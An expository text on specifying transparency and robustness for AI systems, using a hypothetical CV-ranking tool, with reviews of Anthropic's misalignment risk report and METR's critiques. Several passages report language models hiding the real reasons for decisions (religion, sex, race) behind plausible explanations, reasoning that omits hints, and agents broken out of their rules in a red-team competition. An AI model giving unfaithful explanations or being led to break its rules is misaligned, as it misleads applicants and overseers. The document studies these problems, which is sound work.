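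Anthropic publishes its judgements of risk in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, Anthropic argues the point through a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had. Anthropic nevertheless raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

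METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

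The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A review done this way is better evidence of gaps in the company's argument than of how its models behave.

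When assessors agree that a risk is low, their reason matters more than the agreement. Strong safeguards that keep a risk low may also keep it low for the next model, but if the risk is low because the model cannot do much damage, the judgement stops being valid as capabilities grow, and assessors have to repeat it for each new model. An assessor who records only the word "low" leaves out which of these reasons applies.

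In its February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in August. METR had far more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that treats such a threshold as binding has to act once a model crosses it, even if everyone agrees that the present risk is low.

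## Specifying transparency

Transparency means disclosing information about a system and its use. Its effect depends on who receives the information, as METR's access to Anthropic's unpublished examples showed. A rejected applicant, a recruiter and an inspector need different facts about the applicant-ranking tool, so its provider learns very little from the requirement "the tool must be transparent".

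Explainability, the ability to give reasons for a system's outputs, is narrower than transparency. Many writers merge the two. Kowald and colleagues, for example, define a single requirement as the understandability of a system plus information that explains its decisions. Writers also differ over explainability itself. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, collected 15 definitions of explainable AI from 19 studies of its use in education. Three are worded almost identically, so the definitions vary less than their number implies, but another calls explainable AI "a movement", and a fifth describes a technique for analysing how a student learns.

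### Five things to disclose

| What people learn | Who needs it | EU AI Act | A check that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they are dealing with AI | Applicants | Article 50 or 26 | Ask applicants afterwards whether software assessed them |
| How the provider built and tested the system | The employer | Article 13 | Ask a recruiter to find the error rate for group B in the manual |
| What happened in one case | Inspectors and courts | Articles 12 and 13 | Rerun an old application and compare the scores |
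| Why the system gave this output | Recruiters and applicants | Article 13 in part; Article 86 | Change what the explanation names and see whether the result changes |
| What a company does in general | The public | Neither 13 nor 50; Article 49 requires an entry in a public register | Have an outsider recalculate the published rates |

The European expert group's guidelines use "communication" to mean telling people about the AI and "traceability" to mean recording the data and processes behind a decision. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard "datasheet" for documenting where a dataset came from and what it leaves out. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the "model card", a standard format for reporting a model's error rates for different groups. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit.

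Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, how to read its logs and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AI-generated content must also be marked, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) warns designers that the "sparkles" icon many products use for AI features is not enough.

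The applicant-ranking tool processes files and does not interact with people, so Article 50 probably does not cover it unless the employer adds a chatbot. Article 26 still requires the employer to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

### How the explanation methods work

Feature attribution divides a score among the pieces of information, or features, that the model used. A common method adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

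Suppose the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, the average score is 50, and an applicant needs 65 to make the shortlist. One applicant has ten years' experience and a two-year gap in her employment, and she scores 44. For simplicity, assume the model uses only these two features. The software takes only some features from her file, fills in the rest from other applicants' files, and averages the resulting scores.

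| Features taken from her file | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Experience | 70 |
| Gap | 40 |
| Both | 44 |

1. Adding her experience first raises the score by 20, and adding the gap then lowers it by 26.
2. Adding the gap first lowers the score by 10, and adding her experience then raises it by 4.
3. Averaging the two orders gives +12 for experience and −18 for the gap. Together they make −6, the difference between her score and the average.

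Let v(S) be the average score when only the features in the set S come from her file. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over every possible order of adding the features, where S is the set of features added before i. Twenty features give more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Applicants with her experience and an otherwise typical record average 70, which is enough. But she could easily misread the result and wrongly conclude that the gap made no difference, because adding 18 to her score of 44 gives only 62, which is still too low. The values also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared her with shortlisted applicants, whose average might be 75, the two values would have to add up to −31.

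A counterfactual explanation answers her question more directly by describing the smallest change that would have put her on the shortlist. If x is her file and f is the model, the software looks for the file x′ closest to x such that f(x′) is at least 65. It might find that a gap of 14 months instead of 24 would have been enough.

Somebody has to decide what "closest" means, since a ten-month change in an employment gap and a new certificate have no common unit. Some changes are useless as advice because nobody can shorten a past gap, although an applicant who spent it caring for a child would learn that she has grounds to object. More seriously, several small changes may each be enough. If either a shorter gap or a different first name would have changed the result, the provider could write a true letter that mentions only the gap.

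The remaining option is a model simple enough to read, such as a score sheet with three points for each year of experience and 20 for a certificate. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explanations of opaque ones, and that they are often just as accurate when the data consist of well-defined features. Some of the studies that Altukhi and Pradhan reviewed assume that accuracy may require complexity. The provider can test this for its own tool by building both kinds of model and comparing them. If the score sheet rejects 790 qualified applicants a year instead of 780, the employer can decide whether readability justifies the ten extra rejections. The harder problem is that CVs are free text, so another model, which nobody can read, has to turn them into features first.

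### Faithful and plausible explanations

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the system reached its decision, from plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. A score sheet is a faithful explanation of the decision it produces. When a large language model writes reasons for its own decision, nobody can compare them with the computation line by line, so researchers test their faithfulness indirectly.

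*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a small change to the input. If the change flips the decision, a faithful explanation should mention it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If the observer's accuracy is a without the explanation and b with it, their measure is (b − a) / (1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% scores 20%. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, some of which involved predicting which employees would leave their jobs, and used a panel of five models as observers. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those written by other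 models, even stronger ones.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and explained its choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such an explanation can be. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, explaining that the applicant's ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only someone who compares the two can see that neither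 gives the real reason.

The same team had seven models from 2025 decide whom to interview, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions and varying details such as names and pronouns. In many of the tests, sex and race shifted the interview rate by about three to five percentage points, and the models usually did not cite either as a reason. Nearly all these effects favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans. An effect of three points across the tool's 4,000 applications from group B would change a net 120 decisions a year.

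Arcuschin and colleagues counted an effect as hidden only if the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. Saying that sex was "not a factor" counted as citing it. Their figures therefore leave out cases in which a model denied a real influence on its decision, though a recruiter would find such a denial more misleading than silence.

### What a language model's reasoning leaves out

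Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether this reasoning would acknowledge them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

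Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a model one of 498 questions and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The 12 models switched answers in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Acknowledgment rates varied considerably with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear link to model size.

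| Hint | Cases in which it changed the answer | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question give it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least have close parallels in recruitment, where an applicant's file may record that the employer rejected her last year or that a senior manager likes her.

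These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were blunter. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The difference between the reasoning and the final answer, which is normally all an applicant would see, is more robust. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

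A hint can also make a model's reasoning irrelevant to its answer. In an experiment with a small model, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed the probability of the final answer. The model gave the answer suggested by the hint 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. When the hint was present, the reasoning steps mostly made no difference.

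*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is fair because every explanation leaves something out, and a hint might work by drawing attention to evidence that the reasoning does discuss. But it offers little reassurance in hiring, where the omitted factor may be illegal to consider.

A model's written reasoning may help an inspector catch bad decisions even if it is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. The reasoning has not helped if an inspector who reads only the final answers catches just as many errors.

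Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, offers a test that suits rejection letters. The "candidates" were answer options, such as films, each with a short profile. Small models chose one and named a fact missing from another's profile. Rastogi inserted the missing fact and asked again, and for comparison inserted an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. The missing fact changed the choice clearly more often than the irrelevant sentence in one of three designs, so the stated reasons seem to affect the choice somewhat, though not reliably. More important for applicants, the "missing" fact was already in the profile in about 32% of the specific complaints.

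### Whether explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the best recent answer. It pools 33 studies of people choosing between two options and expresses effects in standard deviations. If recruiters' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, for example, an effect of 0.1 would be one percentage point.

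| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against the same advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same comparison, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |

Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The 0.05 is not statistically different from zero, while the weakest studies gave 0.28. No type of explanation did clearly better than the others.

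*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is more favourable to explanations. It covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds that people gained more from AI that explained itself. But it compares people who had AI with people who had none, across experiments that differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

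Explanations may help mainly when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 older studies and compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but no feedback on results, the pairs did worse by 0.31. When people received both, the pairs did better by 0.3, although that estimate rests on 24 results and the true difference could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment.

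Recruitment provides little feedback of this kind. The employer sees how its hires perform but never learns how the 780 qualified applicants it rejected would have performed. It could interview a random sample of rejected applicants, which would also show whether the tool's figures are still accurate.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether it contains anything new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in the second task the explanations added almost nothing that people could not already see. Similarly, a recruiter with a CV in front of her learns little from "experience: +12" but may learn a lot from a pointer to a certificate on page six.

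Explanations can also increase reliance without improving judgement. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanation interfaces improved users' understanding and trust, which partly explained why they relied on the AI too much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations designed to persuade did not appear to improve people's decisions. So an employer should not count explanations as a safeguard against recruiters' habit of accepting the tool's advice.

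All this evidence concerns decision-makers. An applicant can use an explanation differently because she knows her own history. If her rejection letter cites the lack of a driving licence and she has one, she can correct an error that recruiters may never have noticed.

### What AI companies disclose

If the provider builds its tool on another company's model, it can only pass on what that company discloses about the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores the developers of such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the data, labour and other inputs used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

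In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, the best of ten companies scored between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose from 37 that year to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, in December 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data or their models' risks, and that all 13 companies disclose little or nothing about their models' effects on society.

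The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The scores also partly reflect companies' willingness to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six. The models in that edition, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, now have successors.

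A high score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that a company discloses a lot, and a company could earn one by openly describing a bad model. The index finds that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more open, with about five times as many points for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers can refuse to sign a contract without this information, and the tool's provider should likewise insist on it before picking a model.

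### The costs of openness

Companies often object that people will game a system they understand. Some applicants already paste keywords into their CVs in white text that only software can read. The objection is strongest for features that are easy to fake. If a hiring tool gives points for the word "leadership", applicants will add it, but to get points for a certificate that the employer verifies, they have to earn one. A tool that stops working once applicants understand it was probably measuring the wrong thing. The provider can also tell each applicant why she got her result without publishing every weight.

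Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since most people affected by an automated decision do not want the code. The EU's highest court considered the conflict between trade secrets and transparency in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of ten euros a month because of an automated credit score (case C-203/22). It ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used the data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

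Transparency can expose a model to attack. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that some detailed explanations let an outsider reconstruct a model from far fewer queries than its answers alone would require. Explanations that cite similar past cases can also reveal another applicant's file. The provider can reduce both dangers by limiting how often anyone can query the tool, keeping other people's records out of letters, and giving the full technical detail only to inspectors bound to secrecy.

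### A specification for the applicant-ranking tool

The thresholds below are examples, and whoever answers for the tool would have to justify them.

| Commitment | Test | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying, every applicant reads that software ranks applications and what recruiters do with the ranking | Ask 50 recent applicants how the employer assessed them | Fewer than 45 mention software |
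| The manual gives the tool's error rates for both groups | Ask ten recruiters what share of qualified applicants the tool rejects | Fewer than nine find the answer, 30% |
| The log keeps the file, model version, score, cut-off and final decision | Rerun 50 old applications on the version that scored them | Any score differs |
| Each rejection letter names a change that would have put the applicant on the shortlist | Make that change in 200 rejected files and rerun them | Any file still falls short |
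| No letter reports as missing something that the file contains | Have a person check 200 letters against the files | Any letter is wrong |
| The provider publishes yearly counts of applications, shortlisted applicants and known errors | Have an outsider calculate the shortlisting rate | The result is not 25.6% |

Even if 200 letters contain no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, or about 112 of the 7,440 letters a year, so the provider should repeat the test. It should also add an irrelevant sentence to the same files. If that puts many applicants on the shortlist too, the stated reason is not what changed the result. To look for hidden reasons, testers should change names and other details that the letters do not mention, and count every decision that changes as a failure of the explanation.

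In daily use, one warning sign is that most rejection letters give the same reason. Another is that applicants fix the problem described in their letter, reapply with nothing else changed, and are rejected again. If recruiters agree with the tool as often when it is wrong as when it is right, its explanations are not helping them. If 780 qualified people a year receive a rejection letter and none of them objects, the letters probably don't contain enough information for them to recognise a mistake.

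## Specifying and testing robustness

Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions are changed, faulty or hostile. A rejected applicant may receive an accurate explanation of her result even though the result would have been different if she had saved her CV in another format. The provider of the applicant-ranking tool has to decide which changes, faults and attacks to test, and the choice depends a good deal on whose definition of robustness it uses.

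### What each definition leads people to test

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, defined robustness in a 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

The European expert group's guidelines used the broader heading "technical robustness and safety". *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) summarises this as resilience to attack, accurate training data and a fallback plan, with constant reviews for systems that keep learning. The guidelines also include reliability and reproducibility under this heading.

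Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. Its robustness rules cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, as well as feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning trains on its own biased outputs. The article places deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, whereas much academic research uses "robustness" only for resistance to such attacks.

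| Definition | What the provider would test |
|---|---|
| IEEE | Damaged, empty and oversized files, and a rush of applications on closing day |
| EU guidelines | The same, plus attacks, the plan for a breakdown, and whether a second run gives the same score |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, faults in the tool and connected systems, the effect of learning from its own shortlists, and attacks |
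| Much academic research | The smallest change to a CV that alters its result |

A CV-screening tool can be robust in one respect and fail in another. It could handle every damaged file correctly but rank an applicant lower because her CV has two columns, or resist every manipulated CV but crash on the day applications close.

Kowald and colleagues borrow a scheme from the statistician Peter Huber, in which a good model gives nearly the best possible results in the setting it was designed for, gets only slightly worse when conditions differ a little, and does nothing nonsensical or dangerous when they differ a lot. The first property is accuracy, and the other two make up robustness. A CV in an unusual font should therefore get almost the same score as it would in a standard font, but a CV in a language the tool has never processed should go to a recruiter without a score.

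Kowald and colleagues also point out that there is no single notion of robustness, and that the general-purpose scores some researchers have proposed measure only resistance to particular attacks. Calling a system robust therefore means little without specifying which changes it can withstand.

### Measuring accuracy

In its simplest sense, accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Of 10,000 applicants, the hiring tool correctly shortlists 1,820 and correctly rejects 6,660, so its accuracy is 84.8%. But a program that rejected everybody would be 74% accurate, because 7,400 of the applicants are unqualified.

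When one outcome is much more common than the other, Kowald and colleagues recommend measures such as precision and recall. Recall is the share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted, which is 70% for the tool and zero for the program that rejects everybody. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, which for the tool is 1,820 out of 2,560, or 71%.

Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state which accuracy metrics the provider used, but does not prescribe any. McCormack and Bendechache add that the provider must document why its metrics suit the system. An employer that sees only "84.8% accurate" in the instructions should ask for the recall rate.

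### Four kinds of test

**Natural corruption** is unintended damage to an input. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a standard test for image models that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, at five strengths. The equivalents for CVs are crooked scans, missing accents and columns that run together. These tests take little work because the content stays the same, so the tester already knows the right answer.

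**Shift between training and use** means that the cases a model handles in use differ from those it was trained on. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models that did well on the old photographs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones, although nobody had damaged or manipulated the images.

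Shift can have serious results in medicine. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues examined a model that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at the hospital they studied, and at the recommended alert level it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, which is also a reason to test a model where people will use it. The provider of the hiring tool can train on older applications and test on the newest, and should repeat the test when the employer starts recruiting in another country.

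**Worst-case tests** look for the most damaging permitted change to an input. Let x be the input, y the right answer, f the model, and S(x) the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself.

- Ordinary error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y.
- Worst-case error is the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in S(x).

Worst-case error can never be lower than ordinary error, and it depends on the choice of S. If S contains only changes of font, a robust tool should give the same result for every font. If S also includes adding a degree the applicant doesn't have, the right answer may change, and the formula no longer measures a fault.

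**Reproducibility tests** run the system on the same input more than once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency needs to be read together with accuracy.

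### Five layouts of the same CV

Suppose the provider reformats every CV in its test set in five ways: a new font, two columns, a scan, plain text, and a different section order. The wording stays the same. Each new format changes the result for 2% of applicants.

The average failure rate is 2%, so a given layout has a 98% chance of leaving an applicant's result unchanged. If failures are independent, the chance that all five layouts leave it unchanged is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The other 9.6% of applicants would have at least one layout that changes their result.

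| How failures are spread | Applicants with at least one failing layout | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five layouts fail for the same people | 2% | 200 |
| Failures are independent | 9.6% | 961 |
| No applicant has more than one failing layout | 10% | 1,000 |

The provider could truthfully advertise "98% stable" in all three cases. The true figure probably lies between the first two rows, because applicants close to the cut-off are the most likely to change sides whatever the layout. To find it, the provider only needs to count applicants as well as files in the tests it has already run.

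The choice also affects the provider's reported error rate. The tool normally rejects 30% of qualified applicants, or 780 people, and shortlists the other 1,820. If failures are independent, it would reject 175 of those 1,820 under at least one of the five layouts. Adding them to the 780 gives a worst-case rate of 36.7%. The average rate over the five layouts is only 30.8%, partly because the tool also shortlists a few people under a new layout whom it would otherwise have rejected.

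Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy after the change by accuracy before it and capping the ratio at 1. This ratio can miss changes to individual results. If a new layout gives the wrong result to 40 applicants who previously got the right one, and corrects the results of 40 others, the ratio is 1 even though 80 results have changed. The provider should therefore also report the number of changed results.

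Whether the average or the worst case is the right figure depends on how people come to use a layout. The average fairly describes the risk to someone who picks a layout by chance. The worst case matters when people can try several versions and send the best one, or when one group, such as blind applicants, always uses the layout that fails.

One testable commitment is that no single layout changes more than 1% of results, and that no more than 3% of applicants have a result that any of the layouts changes. The tool exceeds the first limit, and also the second if failures are independent. A simple repair is to convert every file to plain text before scoring it. If the conversion works, a new font can no longer affect the result. Scans would still need testing, because the software has to recognise the letters first.

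### Certificates for image models

Five layouts are easy to test one by one, but an attacker who can alter every pixel of a photograph has far too many options to test individually, so testers use programs that search for harmful changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter warn in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a failed search shows only that that particular attack did not work. Stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had seemed sound.

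Their method gives a guarantee instead. It works with any image classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation of σ.
2. Let the model classify every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the alteration to the picture is smaller than the radius

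R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28. With noise of 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so a large majority for one answer remains a majority. Cohen and colleagues measure the size of an alteration by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A radius of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 of 255 brightness levels each.

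In practice, the software can't calculate p₁ exactly, so it estimates p₁ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56.

Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs within a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% within a radius of 3. By 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised the figure for a radius of 0.5 to 71%.

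The certificate covers only changes that are small by this measure, so it may not cover a slight rotation of a photograph, which can alter most of its pixels. The measure suits CVs even less, because a new layout changes thousands of bytes without changing the meaning, while inserting "not" changes a few bytes and reverses a sentence's meaning. For the hiring tool, testing every layout on a fixed list is more useful than using a certificate designed for pictures.

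Researchers also compare image models by attacking them with a standard set of programs. A common test uses small photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In 2024 Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported 75.28% accuracy under attack, then a record, from a model that scored more than 93% on unaltered pictures. A perfect score is not a sensible target on this test. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found in the same year that people reach only about 90% accuracy on the altered pictures, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

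### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Kowald and colleagues write that a model can rarely be both highly robust and highly accurate. They give the example of a face detector that works extremely well with one camera, angle and lighting, but may fail when any of these changes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, makes the best-known argument for such a conflict. It describes an artificial problem with two kinds of clue. One strong clue matches the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker's changes are too small to reverse it. There are also many clues that are each only weakly related to the answer. Together they identify it more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can change each one slightly so that together they indicate the wrong answer.

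Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δ × p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong clue. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is ordinarily right 99% of the time can be right at most 0.01 × 19 = 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that ignores the weak clues is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this example, robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least four percentage points.

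A hiring tool could face the same choice. A verified licence would be a strong clue to whether someone can do a job, while hundreds of small wording choices would be weak clues that applicants can easily copy from each other.

Experiments have also often found that more robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs. As Cohen and colleagues increased the noise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, their models' ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 57% and then to 44%.

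The theorem is correct, but it applies only to problems with the same structure as the one it describes. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that pictures from different categories in four standard collections differed by much more than attackers may change a picture in the usual tests. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures is therefore possible in principle, and Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their result doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues made partial progress the same year by training on extra unlabelled pictures, which improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

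Progress on the ten-category test supports the critics. A well-known robust model from 2018 scored 87% on unaltered pictures and 46% under attack, while the 2024 model scored more than 93% and 75%. Robust models are still somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best models trained without regard to attacks, which exceed 99%.

For ordinary shifts in data, the evidence mostly contradicts the idea that accuracy and robustness conflict. John Miller and colleagues compared many models in 2021 and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. The face detector shows the risk of tuning a system to one narrow setting, but it isn't typical. A provider who claims that weak robustness is unavoidable should have to support the claim with measurements. Converting CVs to plain text, for example, probably wouldn't make the hiring tool less accurate,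 except perhaps for graphic designers, whose layouts are evidence of their skill.

### Language models and agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent's robustness as how its performance changes under rewording, new formatting, failing tools and mild shifts.

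Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded each instruction five ways, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

- Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
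- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats.
- Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still affected results, by amounts that varied widely between models. The latest models were generally a little better.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose a great deal. Results still varied between runs when the researchers turned off random word selection. They attribute this variation to causes such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

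The study covers a narrow range of tasks. Its customer-service benchmark has only 26, because the researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 after other researchers found errors in them. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors. Even so, an employer should not assume that a more capable model will treat the same CV the same way twice. If each recruiter writes her own instructions for the tool, this adds another source of variation, which the employer could remove by having all recruiters use one tested wording.

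Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks. Andy Zou and colleagues studied such attacks in a public competition in 2025, in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. Yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The same arithmetic applies here as with the five layouts. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Larger and more capable models were not much harder to mislead.

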